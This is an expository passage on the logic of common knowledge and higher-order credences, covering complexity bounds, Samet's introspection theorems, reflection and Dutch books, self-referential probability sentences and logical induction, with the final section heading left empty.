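A claim is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. No finite list of nested reports can state all of this, so logics of common knowledge add an operator for it. With this operator, the satisfiability problem for several agents becomes EXPTIME-complete, according to *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*. EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in exponential time, and it includes all of PSPACE. EXPTIME-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP. For a single agent who always knows what it knows, common knowledge is the same as knowledge, so the operator adds nothing.

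Common knowledge is harder because one short statement can impose a rule at every level of nesting. Suppose thirty basic claims represent the binary digits of a number that starts at 0. The rule is that if the number is even, X is certain it is one higher than it actually is, and if the number is odd and below its maximum, Y is certain of this. If this rule is common knowledge, any model must contain a chain of 2³⁰ worlds, one for each number. The tableau procedure would have to keep the whole chain in memory. Formulas like this can also describe games that last for exponentially many moves, which makes the problem EXPTIME-hard.

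The lower bound also applies to credences, because certainty can replace knowledge in these formulas, just as it replaced necessity in the formulas of D. Halpern and Shore's *Reasoning About Common Knowledge with Infinitely Many Agents* (2018) shows that the matching exponential-time upper bound for knowledge holds even for infinite groups, provided that an algorithm can determine the sizes of certain sets of agents.

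A similar effect can occur with one agent in Fagin and Halpern's framework. Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár note that some logics in this framework are EXPTIME-complete. If CONS holds, a rule the agent knows applies to every world that a chain of its credences can reach, however long the chain. Without UNIF or SDP, the credences can change at each step, so a short formula can again require a very long chain.

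*A First-Order Logic for Reasoning about Knowledge and Probability* (2019) contrasts two ways to define common knowledge when the members of a group are confident but not certain. Suppose the required level of confidence is 0.8. In the version the paper attributes to Monderer and Samet, everyone must have a credence of at least 0.8 in a statement A, a credence of at least 0.8 that everyone meets this first condition, and so on. Fagin and Halpern's second condition instead requires a credence of at least 0.8 in the conjunction of A and the statement that everyone meets the first condition.

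Someone could give probability 0.8 to A, 0.8 to the claim that everyone meets the first condition, and only 0.6 to both together. This person would satisfy the first two steps of Monderer and Samet's definition but not those of Fagin and Halpern's. If the required confidence is 1, the two definitions agree, since being certain of two claims is the same as being certain of their conjunction. Fagin and Halpern argued that their version is better suited to problems such as coordinated attack, in which two generals must attack together but can communicate only by messengers who may not arrive.

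## Credences about credences when a principle ties the levels together

Suppose a system reports a credence of 0.6 in A, and says it is 50% sure that this credence is 0.8 and 50% sure that it is 0.4. If nothing ties the levels together, the list is coherent, because the system may be mistaken about its own credences. The two principles mentioned in the first section limit such mistakes. Certainty of one's own credences requires a system that has a credence to be sure that it has it. Averaging, which is weaker, requires a credence to equal the mean of the values the system thinks it may have, weighted by how probable the system thinks each value is.

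| Credence in A | What the system thinks this credence is | No principle | Averaging | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 or 0.4, 50% each | coherent | coherent | incoherent |
| 0.7 | 0.8 or 0.4, 50% each | coherent | incoherent | incoherent |
| 0.6 | 0.6 for sure | coherent | coherent | coherent |

The first list satisfies averaging because 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, even though the system assigns zero probability to its credence being 0.6. Changing that credence to 0.7 breaks the equation. Both principles also make the check easier. It is NP-complete under either principle, however deep the nesting, but PSPACE-complete with unlimited nesting and no principle.

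### Being certain of one's own credences

Samet (1997), in *On the Triviality of High-Order Probabilistic Beliefs*, calls the certainty principle "triviality" because, under it, credences about ordinary facts determine all credences about credences. For example, a system with a credence of 0.6 in A must give probability 1 to having that credence and 0 to having any other.

The principle also covers credences that the system lacks. If its credence in A is 0.6, the system is certain that it is 0.6, and therefore certain that it is not 0.8. Ordinary logics of belief, which don't use numbers, need separate axioms for the beliefs someone has and the beliefs they lack. Positive introspection is the axiom that whoever believes something believes that they believe it, and negative introspection is the axiom that whoever does not believe something believes that they do not.

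Samet proved that certainty holds throughout a model exactly when the worlds can be divided into cells such that all the worlds in a cell have the same distribution, and that distribution gives the cell probability 1. In such a model, if the system has credence p in a claim at one world, it has the same credence at every world in the cell, so it gives probability 1 to having that credence. For the converse, suppose certainty holds, and group the worlds by their distributions. For any two groups, some claim has a different probability in each. At a world in one group, the system is certain of its own credence in that claim, so it gives the other group probability 0. The same is true of every other group, so the system gives probability 1 to the group that contains its world.

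Game theorists usually assume that players are certain of their own credences. In the 1960s, John Harsanyi built this assumption into his models of games where players are unsure of one another's beliefs. *Probability Logic for Harsanyi Type Spaces* (2014) gives a complete set of axioms for such models.

A betting argument also supports the principle. An opponent can sell the system in the example a ticket on "my credence in A is 0.8" and another on "my credence in A is 0.4", for 0.5 each. If the credence is really 0.6, neither ticket pays and the system loses 1. The same kind of bet works against anyone who gives positive probability to a credence they don't have. However, settling these bets requires a way to find out the system's credence that is more reliable than the system's own opinion. The argument has little force against a system that has no access to such a method.

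### Removing the nesting

Under certainty, every nested statement is equivalent to one without nesting, as de Carvalho Ferreira, Fisher and van der Hoek (2007) showed in *Specifying and Reasoning about Uncertain Agents*. Their models have one distribution for all worlds, so a statement such as Cr(B) ≥ t is true in every world or in none. This gives a rule for moving it outwards. The statement

Cr(F or (G and Cr(B) ≥ t)) ≥ s

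is equivalent to

(Cr(F or G) ≥ s and Cr(B) ≥ t) or (Cr(F) ≥ s and Cr(B) < t).

If the inner statement is true, it can be dropped from the bracket. If it is false, the part containing G is false too, which leaves only F. Repeating this step moves every credence statement to the outermost level. For example, "I am at least 50% sure that my credence in A is at least 0.8" becomes "my credence in A is at least 0.8", which contradicts a report of 0.6.

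De Carvalho Ferreira and her co-authors apply the method to a planning puzzle. A robot has two packages, one of which contains a bomb, and it can defuse the bomb by dunking the right package in a toilet. Each dunk has a probability of about 0.1 of clogging the toilet. The target is a probability of at least 0.8 that the bomb is defused and the toilet is clear. If the robot dunks both packages, it is certain that the bomb is defused and that its own credence in a clear toilet is 0.8. Without the nesting, these are plain reports of 1 and 0.8, which together meet the target. If it dunks only one package, the probability that the bomb is defused is 0.5, so the list that includes the target is incoherent.

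### A short certificate at any depth

Moving statements outwards can make a list much longer, because each step copies parts of the formula. A certificate can avoid the copying by recording truth values instead:

1. For every credence statement in the list, including those inside others, guess whether it is true or false.
2. Replace each inner statement with its guessed truth value. Every remaining statement is about the probability of a plain formula.
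3. Guess which basic claims are true in the actual world, and check that the whole list comes out true.
4. Check that a single distribution makes the statements guessed true come out true and the others false.

The substitution is safe because, in Samet's cells, a credence statement has the same truth value in the actual world as in every world with positive probability. The last step uses a plain list with inequalities. If an equation is guessed false, the certificate also records whether the credence is above or below the stated number. With m credence statements, the small-model property guarantees a distribution over at most m + 1 worlds, so the certificate is short and the problem is in NP. It is NP-complete because plain lists are a special case.

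In the 0.6 example, if the certificate marks "my credence in A is 0.8" as true, it conflicts with the direct report. If it marks the statement as false, the nested report gives a probability of 0.5 to a falsehood. Neither option works, and the same is true for any answer strictly between 0 and 1 to a question about the system's own credences. An evaluator who assumes the system is certain of its own credences can reject such an answer without solving any equations.

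De Carvalho Ferreira and colleagues also state that the problem is NP-complete, but their argument does not establish membership in NP. They translate a formula into an integer program, and integer programming is known to be NP-complete. However, the program has one unknown for each world, so a formula with n basic claims produces 2ⁿ unknowns, and a certificate that is short relative to the program can still be exponentially long relative to the formula. Their conclusion is still correct, because their logic only allows weights that are multiples of a fixed fraction. If that fraction is a tenth, for example, at most ten worlds can have positive weight, and a certificate can list them all.

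For beliefs without numerical probabilities, *Characterizing the NP-PSPACE Gap in the Satisfiability Problem for Modal Logic* traces the same drop in complexity to negative introspection. Satisfiability is NP-complete for the standard systems that include this axiom and PSPACE-complete for those without it, even if they include positive introspection.

### What averaging allows

The philosophers Brian Skyrms and Richard Jeffrey reject certainty but regard averaging as essential. The model below makes the 0.6 example coherent under averaging. World 0 is the actual world.

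| World | A | Weight on 0 | Weight on 1 | Weight on 2 | Weight on 3 | Weight on 4 | Credence in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 1 | true | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | false | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | true | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | false | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Worlds 1 and 2 form a cell where the system is certain that its credence in A is 0.8, and worlds 3 and 4 form a cell where it is certain that its credence is 0.4. At world 0, which is in neither cell, the system's distribution is an equal mixture of the two cells' distributions. The system assigns world 0 probability zero at every world.

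Samet proved that every finite model where averaging holds throughout consists of a set of cells and possibly some extra worlds, which receive no weight and whose own distributions are mixtures of the cells' distributions. The proof treats the model as a Markov chain, a random walk in which the probability of moving to a given world is the probability that the current world's distribution assigns to it.

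After one step, the chance that the walker is in a world where F is true equals the current credence in F. After two steps, it equals the average of the credences in F that the system thinks it may have. Averaging makes these two numbers equal for every claim, so any number of steps has the same effect as one. The chance that the walker is in a world to which it might fail to return tends to zero as the number of steps grows. Because this chance is the same after every step, it must already be zero after the first step. The remaining worlds form groups that the walker never leaves. Within a group, the long-run frequencies do not depend on the starting point, so all its worlds have the same distribution.

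It follows that a system that satisfies averaging may be unsure of its credences but must be certain that it is sure of them. In world 0, the system doesn't know whether its credence in A is 0.8 or 0.4, but in every world it considers possible, it knows its credence in A. If it adds that there is a 10% chance that it is unsure of this credence, its list becomes incoherent under averaging. The only coherent answer is 0, which makes the system certain, falsely, that it knows its credence in A.

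This is awkward for Skyrms and Jeffrey, who want to allow genuine doubt. But Samet's theorem requires averaging to hold in every world, including those the system only considers possible. Suppose a system splits its weight equally between two worlds. In the first, A is true and the system's credence in A is 0.7. In the second, A is false and its credence is 0.3. In each of these worlds, the system also divides all its weight between the same two worlds. Its actual credence in A is 0.5, the mean of 0.7 and 0.3, and averaging holds for every other claim too. In the first world, however, the mean is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 instead of 0.7, and in the second it is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 instead of 0.3. The system therefore satisfies averaging but is certain that it doesn't. A defender of doubt could accept this, though it is a strange position for someone who thinks that rationality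 requires averaging.

### Reflection on present credences

Reflection, in the form Samet studies, requires one's credence in A, conditional on one's credence in A being x, to be x. In the model above, "A is true and my credence in A is 0.8" has probability 0.4, and "my credence in A is 0.8" has probability 0.5. The conditional credence in A is therefore 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, as reflection requires.

Reflection implies averaging, since adding up these products over all possible values of x gives the credence in A. Samet showed that the converse also holds if averaging applies throughout the model. Suppose the system had reported 0.3 for "A is true and my credence in A is 0.8". Its credence in A, conditional on that credence being 0.8, would then be 0.6, which violates reflection. An evaluator who checked the average only for A would miss the error, because that average is correct, but applying averaging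 to the compound claim reveals it. If the system's credence in A were 0.8, it would be certain that it had that credence and would give the compound claim 0.8. If its credence in A were 0.4, it would give the compound claim 0. The mean is 0.4, so a report of 0.3 is incoherent.

Halpern (2013) studies the same principle in *The Relationship Between Knowledge, Belief, and Certainty*, calling it Miller's principle after the philosopher David Miller. One theorem there states that the principle holds only if every world gives weight only to worlds with its own distribution, which would make the principle as strong as certainty. The model for the 0.6 example is a counterexample, because world 0 gives all its weight to worlds with different distributions and the principle still holds at every world. The theorem fails because it doesn't account for worlds that have probability zero.

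### Checking averaging

The literature on averaging seems to contain no complexity bound for this check, but one follows from Samet's structure theorem. Suppose a list of m credence statements is true in some almost-partitioned model of this kind. If the actual world lies in a cell, the certificate for certainty applies. Otherwise, that world's distribution is a mixture of the cells' distributions, possibly very many of them.

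Each cell assigns m probabilities, one to each formula that appears inside a credence statement, and the actual world's m probabilities are a weighted average of the cells' probabilities. By Carathéodory's theorem, which also limits the number of worlds needed for a plain list, m + 1 cells are enough to produce the same average. Every credence statement has a fixed truth value within a cell, so the formulas inside the statements become plain, and m + 1 worlds are enough to reproduce the cell's probabilities. The model therefore needs at most (m + 1)² + 1 worlds, or 10,202 for a list with 100 credence statements.

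The weights must also be short enough to write down. The certificate records which credence statements are true in each cell and which worlds the cell contains. The unknowns are the weights that the actual world gives to these worlds. A statement about the credence in a cell then becomes a linear condition, by the same multiplication that handles conditional probabilities. In the example, let u₁ and u₂ be the weights of worlds 1 and 2, and u₃ and u₄ those of worlds 3 and 4:

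- u₁ = 0.8 × (u₁ + u₂), since the credence in the first cell is 0.8.
- u₃ = 0.4 × (u₃ + u₄), since the credence in the second cell is 0.4.
- u₁ + u₂ = 0.5 and u₃ + u₄ = 0.5, since the system gives each cell a probability of 0.5.

These equations force u₁ + u₃ = 0.6, so a direct report of 0.6 passes and one of 0.7 fails. In general, there are polynomially many linear conditions, and Kokkinis's bound on the length of the weights applies, so the check is in NP. It is again NP-complete because it includes checking plain lists. *A Logic for Reasoning about Upper Probabilities* (2014) obtains NP-completeness in a similar way for a logic where a set of distributions represents an agent's uncertainty. A satisfiable formula in that logic needs only polynomially many distributions over a small set of worlds.

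Averaging is also useful when a system gives ranges instead of exact values. Suppose it is 50% sure that its credence in A is between 0.8 and 0.9, and 50% sure that it is between 0.4 and 0.5. The lower ends average 0.6 and the upper ends average 0.7, so the direct answer must lie between 0.6 and 0.7. Under certainty, the system would have to put all its probability on the range that contains the direct answer.

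### Present, later and better-informed credences

The numbers in the 0.6 example are ordinary if they describe what the system will think tomorrow. Suppose a coming weather forecast will raise its credence in rain to 0.8 or lower it to 0.4, with equal probability. The system can be certain that its credence is 0.6 today and unsure what it will be tomorrow. An evaluator therefore has to specify in the question whether it is about today's credence or tomorrow's.

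Samet stresses that the two cases also differ formally. Present credences about present credences need only one distribution per world, whereas present credences about later ones need two. Someone else's opinion or an objective chance may also take the place of the later credence. De Carvalho Ferreira and colleagues consider an agent that has a 50% chance of holding a fair coin and a 50% chance of holding one that lands heads with probability 0.8. This description is always false in their logic, because both levels refer to the agent's own credence and the logic can express only the resulting credence of 0.65 in heads. The description would be consistent if the inner probabilities were properties of the coin.

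In another of Halpern's examples, a weather forecaster says that rain is likely. A listener who considers the forecaster unreliable might give a probability below 1/3 to "the probability of rain is at least 1/2". If both probabilities were the listener's own and certainty held, giving that claim a probability below 1/3 would mean only that the listener's credence in rain was below 1/2.

Miller's principle is much more plausible when applied to someone better informed. Given that an expert's probability for rain is 0.8, one's own should be 0.8. In 1986 the logician Haim Gaifman studied a stronger version that also allows conditioning on any other facts about the expert's probabilities. His structure theorem implies that one must then be certain that the expert is certain of the expert's own probabilities. To see why, let D be a complete description of the expert's distribution. Given D, one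 is certain of D and one's credences must match the expert's, so the expert must also be certain of D. The worlds again fall into cells, one for each distribution the expert may have, and one's own distribution is a mixture of these distributions. The linear conditions used for averaging can therefore also be used to check reports about a single expert.

The check gets harder if a list can mention any number of later dates. Suppose each day's credences average the next day's, and the system is always certain of its current ones. Two players take turns setting claims to true or false, as in the game in the previous section. The system reports that it is certain of the following:

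- Each day it will learn the first player's move for that day, and it will also be certain of the second player's reply.
- Its credence in the first player's next move will still be 0.5.
- The second player will win.

These reports are coherent exactly when the second player has a winning strategy, because each reply is fixed before the next move is known and both possible moves must lead to a win. Checking coherence is therefore at least as hard as deciding who wins, so it is PSPACE-hard even though no report is nested more than two levels deep. If the number of dates is fixed, polynomially many worlds are enough and the problem stays in NP.

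### Van Fraassen's Dutch book

In *Belief and the Will* (1984), Bas van Fraassen proposed the principle of reflection, under which one's credence in A today, given that one's credence in A tomorrow will be x, should be x. He supported it with a Dutch book whose bets are placed at two different times.

Suppose a system is 50% sure that its credence in rain at the weekend will be 0.8 tomorrow. Given that it will be 0.8, however, the system's present credence in rain is only 0.6. The opponent proceeds as follows:

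1. Today, the opponent buys from the system a ticket on rain for 0.6, on the condition that the bet is off if tomorrow's credence is not 0.8.
2. Also today, the opponent sells the system a fifth of a ticket on "my credence tomorrow will be 0.8", for 0.1.
3. Tomorrow, if the credence is 0.8, the opponent sells the system a ticket on rain for 0.8.

If tomorrow's credence is 0.8, the two rain tickets cancel out and the system loses 0.2 on their prices. It gains 0.1 on the other ticket, so it loses 0.1 overall. If tomorrow's credence is anything else, the rain bet is off and the system loses the 0.1 it paid for the other ticket. The loss is the same in both cases, so the opponent doesn't need to know anything about the weather.

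Each day's credences may be coherent on their own, so this is not a Dutch book in de Finetti's sense. David Christensen objected in 1991 that an opponent can use the same method to exploit two people who disagree, such as a married couple, and that this doesn't make either of them irrational. The loss shows that today's and tomorrow's credences conflict, but we need a further reason to think that today's are the ones that should change.

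The objection is more pressing when someone foresees that their judgment will be impaired. Ulysses knows that when he hears the Sirens, he will be confident that it is safe to steer towards them. If he expects to have a credence of 0.9, reflection requires him to have a credence of 0.9 now, which would be absurd. An opponent could profit from his present caution only by betting with him again while he is under the spell. He should have the crew tie him to the mast rather than adopt the Sirens' opinion in advance.

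Van Fraassen (1995) replied to examples of this kind with a more general account that does not rely on Dutch books. His principle requires only that a present credence lie within the range of the credences one thinks one may have later. If the possible later credences are 0.4 and 0.8, a present credence of 0.7 satisfies this principle, although it violates averaging unless 0.8 is three times as likely as 0.4. Ulysses still violates van Fraassen's principle if his state under the spell counts as an opinion, so the reply depends on whether it does.

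Another response is to restrict the principle. Spohn (2023) says it is well known that reflection holds only under restrictions, and proposes a fuller principle that combines it with a backward-looking one. Reflection holds, for example, if the person is certain to learn exactly one of several mutually exclusive pieces of evidence and to update on it by the usual rule for conditional probabilities. Today's credence is then the average of tomorrow's possible credences, by the law of total probability. The weather forecast example meets this condition, but the Sirens example does not. An evaluator should therefore ask whether the system expects to forget something or reason badly before treating a violation as an error.

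The betting argument also assumes that people know their own credences well enough to bet on them. Van Fraassen (2023), in *Reflection and conditionalization*, reports that Michael Rescorla has examined how reflection, updating and Dutch books are related when this assumption is weakened.

### Is it rational to doubt one's own credences?

The case for doubting that people always know their own credences is clearest if a credence is a disposition to bet and choose in certain ways, because people can be wrong about how they would act. Skyrms suggested reading Miller's principle as a rule for someone who may not know their own credences. A later section discusses the empirical question of whether language models know theirs.

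Many logicians find this kind of doubt hard to accept, because they regard awareness of a belief as part of having it. Samet adds a difficulty that arises only for degrees of belief. Someone unsure of their credence gives some probability to credences they don't have, and it is unclear what makes one number their real credence and not the others. Samet finds it "somewhat satisfactory" to treat the mean of the candidates as the real credence. This answer is limited because, as the 0.6 example shows, the mean need not be one of the candidates.

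People can also doubt which credence they ought to have. Dorst argues in *Higher-Order Uncertainty* (2018) that this doubt is often rational even for people who know exactly what their credences are. In one case, a pilot has worked out that 10,000 feet is a safe altitude and then hears over the radio that a lack of oxygen may be affecting their judgement. The pilot's credence that the altitude is safe is 0.7, but the evidence, including the warning, may justify only 0.6.

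In Dorst's model, the pilot's original reasoning supports a credence of 0.8 if it is good and 0.4 if it is bad. The credence that is rational overall depends on how likely the pilot should think each possibility is:

| Probability that the reasoning supports 0.8 | Probability that it supports 0.4 | Rational credence that the altitude is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

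The second row has the same numbers as the 0.6 example, but here they are sensible. The 0.8 and 0.4 are the credences the pilot should have if all doubts about the evidence were removed, and 0.6 is the right credence while the doubts remain.

But averaging fails when applied to the overall rational credence itself. When 0.7 is rational, the pilot should give probability 0.75 to 0.7 being rational and 0.25 to 0.6 being rational, so the mean is 0.675, not 0.7. Dorst notes that reflection about rational credences would require people to be certain that they can always tell what their evidence supports, which parallels Samet's theorem. He favours weaker principles such as Simple Trust, under which one's credence should be at least t given that the rational credence is at least t. Another option is Adam Elga's New Reflection, which takes into account that someone who learns which credences are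 rational has learned something those credences may not yet reflect.

Dorst argues mainly from disagreement. Suppose two equally able people have the same evidence, and one discovers that the other is much more confident of some claim. It seems reasonable for the less confident person to become more confident. But this makes sense only if that person was unsure what the evidence supported, since otherwise they could not have learned anything about it from the other's opinion.

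Opponents reply that nobody can fairly be criticised for breaking a requirement they could not identify. They propose to explain the pilot's doubt by distinguishing two standards. The pilot is unsure what an ideal reasoner would think, but can be sure what a fallible person should think, namely the average of the credences an ideal reasoner might have. Dorst answers that fallible people can also be unsure how to calculate this average, because they must use the weights they ought to have, not just the ones they happen to have. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* examines the proposal that people should treat their own reasoning like any other instrument and trust it more or less depending on its condition. It argues that this approach cannot accommodate real uncertainty about what rationality requires, and suggests that cases like the pilot's may not involve such uncertainty.

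## Reports that refer to themselves

The nested reports in the previous two sections are all about simpler claims. "I am 70% sure that my credence in A is 0.8" is about the credence in A, and A mentions no credences, so a checker can start with A and work outwards. Sentence G, "my credence in this very sentence is below one half", has no such starting point, because whether it is true depends on the credence in G, which should itself depend on whether G is true.

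The formal languages used so far cannot express G, because they build every credence statement from a shorter formula. Campbell-Moore (2015) points out in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability. A Kripkean Proposal* that most of them also cannot express general statements such as "Annie is certain that Billy has some credence strictly between 0 and 1". To express such statements, a language needs names for its own sentences, usually code numbers. If it also contains basic arithmetic, the diagonal lemma, which is used to prove Gödel's incompleteness theorem, guarantees that it contains a sentence like G.

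Self-reference can also arise by accident. In one of Campbell-Moore's examples, a candidate called Smith says that he does not have high credence in anything the next prime minister says that day. He does not know that he is the next prime minister. In another, adapted from Hilary Greaves, an insecure boss will promote Alice if and only if her credence that she will be promoted is below one half. If Alice knows this, "I will be promoted" works like G.

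### Why no exact value works

Suppose a system is coherent, understands when G is true, and is certain of its own credences. If its credence in G is below one half, say 0.3, it is certain of this and therefore certain that G is true, so its credence should be 1. If its credence is one half or more, it is certain that G is false, so its credence should be 0. Under these assumptions, no credence in G is coherent.

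Not all self-reference is paradoxical. Suppose a yoga teacher correctly tells a student that she will manage a handstand if and only if her credence that she will is at least one half. Credences of 0 and 1 would each match the resulting outcome, but no value in between would.

The method for checking a system that is certain of its own credences still applies. The evaluator adds "G is true exactly when my credence in G is below one half" as a report with probability 1, then guesses whether the system's credence in G is below one half. Either guess leads to a contradiction, even though the system hasn't reported any credence in G. The problem is with the question, because no answer to it could be coherent.

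If no constraint links a system's credences to its credences about those credences, every answer is coherent. For example, a system can have a credence of 0.4 in G if it assigns 0.6 to a world where its credence in G is 1 and G is therefore false. Requiring averaging throughout a finite model restores the paradox, because by Samet's theorem such a model contains worlds where the system is certain of its own credences.

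Even a much weaker kind of self-knowledge leads to a contradiction. *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2024) considers the principle that whoever is certain of a claim is certain of being certain of it. Let H be the sentence "my credence in H is not 1". If the system's credence in H were 1, it would be certain that its credence was 1, and so certain of both H and its negation. A coherent system cannot be, so its credence in H is not 1, which proves H. But a coherent system must give credence 1 to anything it can prove, so its credence in H must also be 1. The proof treats the principle as an axiom, so it doesn't rule out a system that satisfies the principle without being certain of it.

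### Caie's argument against coherence

Michael Caie argued in *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013) that sentences like G can make it rational to be incoherent. One of his arguments is the conflict between coherence and self-knowledge. Another concerns accuracy. Accuracy arguments usually compare credences in every possible world, but Caie considers only the world that would be actual if the agent had the credences in question. Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, works through the result for the Brier score:

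| Credence in G | Credence in "not G" | Is G true? | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | no | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | no | 0.125 |

The first row shows the best accuracy a coherent pair can achieve, and the second shows the best accuracy any pair can achieve. An agent who wants to be accurate should therefore choose the second pair, 0.5 and 1, which add up to 1.5.

The betting test also stops working. If the credence in G is below one half, G is true, and an opponent can buy a ticket on it for less than 0.5 and collect 1. If the credence is at least one half, G is false, and the opponent can sell a worthless ticket for at least 0.5. The agent loses at least 0.5 either way, even if its credences in G and "not G" add up to 1. De Finetti's theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the reports don't affect which world is actual. Campbell-Moore concludes that an agent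 should not use its credences as betting odds here.

She also rejects Caie's accuracy rule because of what it recommends for other sentences. For "my credence in this sentence is at most one half", the rule recommends a credence of 0.5. The sentence is then true, but the agent is only 50% sure that its credence is at most one half, so giving up coherence doesn't restore self-knowledge. The rule can also recommend a credence of 0.5 in G and 0 in a logically equivalent sentence, or even a negative credence if negative credences are allowed. For some sentences, the recommendation depends on whether one squares the errors or adds up their sizes. These problems go well beyond the loss of coherence, and they seem a good reason to reject the rule.

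Campbell-Moore prefers to judge possible credences from the agent's present position, in line with Konek and Levinstein's view that credences should fit the world, not change the world to fit them. This avoids Caie's conclusion but leaves the agent without a stable answer. If its credence in G is 1/3, G is true and a credence of 1 looks best. Once it moves to 1, G is false and 0 looks best, and the switching never ends.

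One way to stop the cycle is to no longer require each credence to be a single number. Campbell-Moore adapts Saul Kripke's theory of truth so that a sentence like G can have a range of probabilities, such as 0 to 1. She also restates self-knowledge to apply only when the theory counts a statement about a credence as true, which removes the contradiction. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, recommends suspending judgement and represents this with imprecise credences. A sentence about suspended judgement can then recreate the paradox, and Bowen responds by proposing an indeterminate attitude.

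Andy Egan and Adam Elga argue that Alice could not rationally believe what she has learned about her boss, because no one should believe that their own opinions are reliably wrong. As Campbell-Moore notes, this reply doesn't work for G, because arithmetic alone proves under what condition G is true.

The remaining option is to keep coherence and single-number probabilities but weaken the requirement that the system know its own credences. Roush (2016), in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs*, supports this by arguing that even someone badly wrong about their own beliefs need not be open to a sure loss.

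### Self-knowledge within strict intervals

*Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, shows how little self-knowledge has to be given up. It came out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the result as a loophole in Alfred Tarski's theorem that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences. Such a language can, however, contain its own probability function P if the function satisfies this principle for every sentence F and all fractions a and b:

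if a < P(F) < b, then P("a < P(F) < b") = 1.

A system that satisfies the principle knows its credences to any desired precision, but may be unsure of their exact values. *Walkthrough of Definability of Truth* derives the credence in G. If it were 0.4, the system would be certain that it was between 0.3 and 0.45, and therefore certain that G was true. If it were 0.6, the system would be certain that G was false. Both cases are contradictory, and the same argument rules out every value except 0.5. The system is then certain that its credence is within any positive distance of 0.5, but this doesn't settle whether it is below 0.5. The system gives that claim a probability of 0.5 because the claim is equivalent to G. If the threshold in G were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the credence would be 0.3.

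To prove that one assignment can satisfy the principle for all sentences at once, Christiano and his co-authors use a fixed-point theorem. For each coherent assignment P, they consider all the coherent assignments that are certain of every true statement of the form "a < P(F) < b". If P is itself one of these, it satisfies the principle. For G alone, the idea looks like this:

| Credence in G | Credences it permits under exact self-knowledge | Credences it permits under the interval principle |
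|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | anything from 0 to 1 |
| above 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

A credence is a fixed point if it is among the values permitted when the system holds it. If the system knows its own credence exactly, the permitted value jumps from 1 to 0 at 0.5, so there is no fixed point. If it knows its credence only to within an interval, every value from 0 to 1 is permitted at 0.5, so 0.5 is a fixed point.

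Kakutani's theorem extends this to infinitely many sentences. It applies because the coherent assignments form a convex, compact set, each of them permits a non-empty convex set of assignments, and limits preserve this relation. That is, if assignments Pₙ approach P, and assignments Qₙ permitted by them approach Q, then P permits Q. The strict inequalities ensure this last condition. If P(F) lies strictly between a and b, then Pₙ(F) eventually does too. From then on, each Qₙ assigns probability 1 to the sentence saying that F's probability lies strictly between a and b, and so does Q.

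In this solution, if G is true, the credence in G falls short of 0.5 by more than 1/n for some whole number n, so the system gives probability at least 0.5 to the claim that such an n exists. Yet it gives probability 0 to any particular number, such as 10 or 1,000, being such an n. The number n could exist only in a non-standard model of arithmetic, which contains extra "whole numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that every coherent assignment satisfying the interval principle gives all its probability to such models.

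The system also can't fully endorse its own way of reasoning. According to *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, the system must assign probability 0 to the claim that it is both coherent and satisfies a version of the interval principle stated in its own language.

### Why no algorithm computes the assignment

Kakutani's theorem shows that a suitable assignment exists but gives no way to compute it. No algorithm can compute one, even approximately, because coherence over all the sentences of arithmetic is already too strong a requirement. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) explains that a coherent assignment gives probability 1 to every provable sentence, including every sentence that correctly states the output of a computation that finishes.

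No algorithm can estimate each probability to within 1/4. Suppose one could, and let it output "likely" if its estimate is above 1/2 and "unlikely" otherwise. By the diagonal lemma, some sentence K is true exactly when the algorithm outputs "unlikely" for K. If it outputs "unlikely", one can prove K by retracing the computation, so K has probability 1 and the output should have been "likely". If it outputs "likely", one can disprove K in the same way, so K has probability 0 and the output should have been "unlikely".

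*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) uses Tarski's theorem to show that no formula of arithmetic can even define an assignment that gives probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic, provable or not.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that avoids this obstacle by revising its probabilities indefinitely. Each day, it sets a price for a ticket on each of a finite number of sentences, while a separate process gradually proves theorems. The prices must prevent any trading strategy that a computer can carry out efficiently from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount, though a strategy may still make some money. This requirement is weaker than de Finetti's, which rules out any sure gain, however small or hard to find.

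The prices converge, and *Logical Induction* proves that their limits are coherent. The algorithm's knowledge of its own prices also improves. If the price of a sentence on a given day is clearly inside an interval, the algorithm becomes nearly certain, as the days pass, that the price on that day is inside it.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) considers a series of sentences, one for each day n, each true exactly when its own price on day n is below 0.5. The prices converge to 0.5. If they repeatedly fell to 0.4, those sentences would be true, and a trader could buy tickets at 0.4 and collect 1 on each. If they repeatedly rose to 0.6, those sentences would be false, and a trader could sell worthless tickets at 0.6.

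None of this guarantees coherence on any particular day. Today's prices for a claim and its negation may not add up to 1, and the algorithm may give a low price to a sentence that someone will prove tomorrow. No algorithm can compute, for each sentence, how long to wait until its price is within, say, 0.1 of its limit. If one could, we could wait that long for each sentence and so approximate a coherent assignment, which the argument about K rules out.

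### What a checker should do

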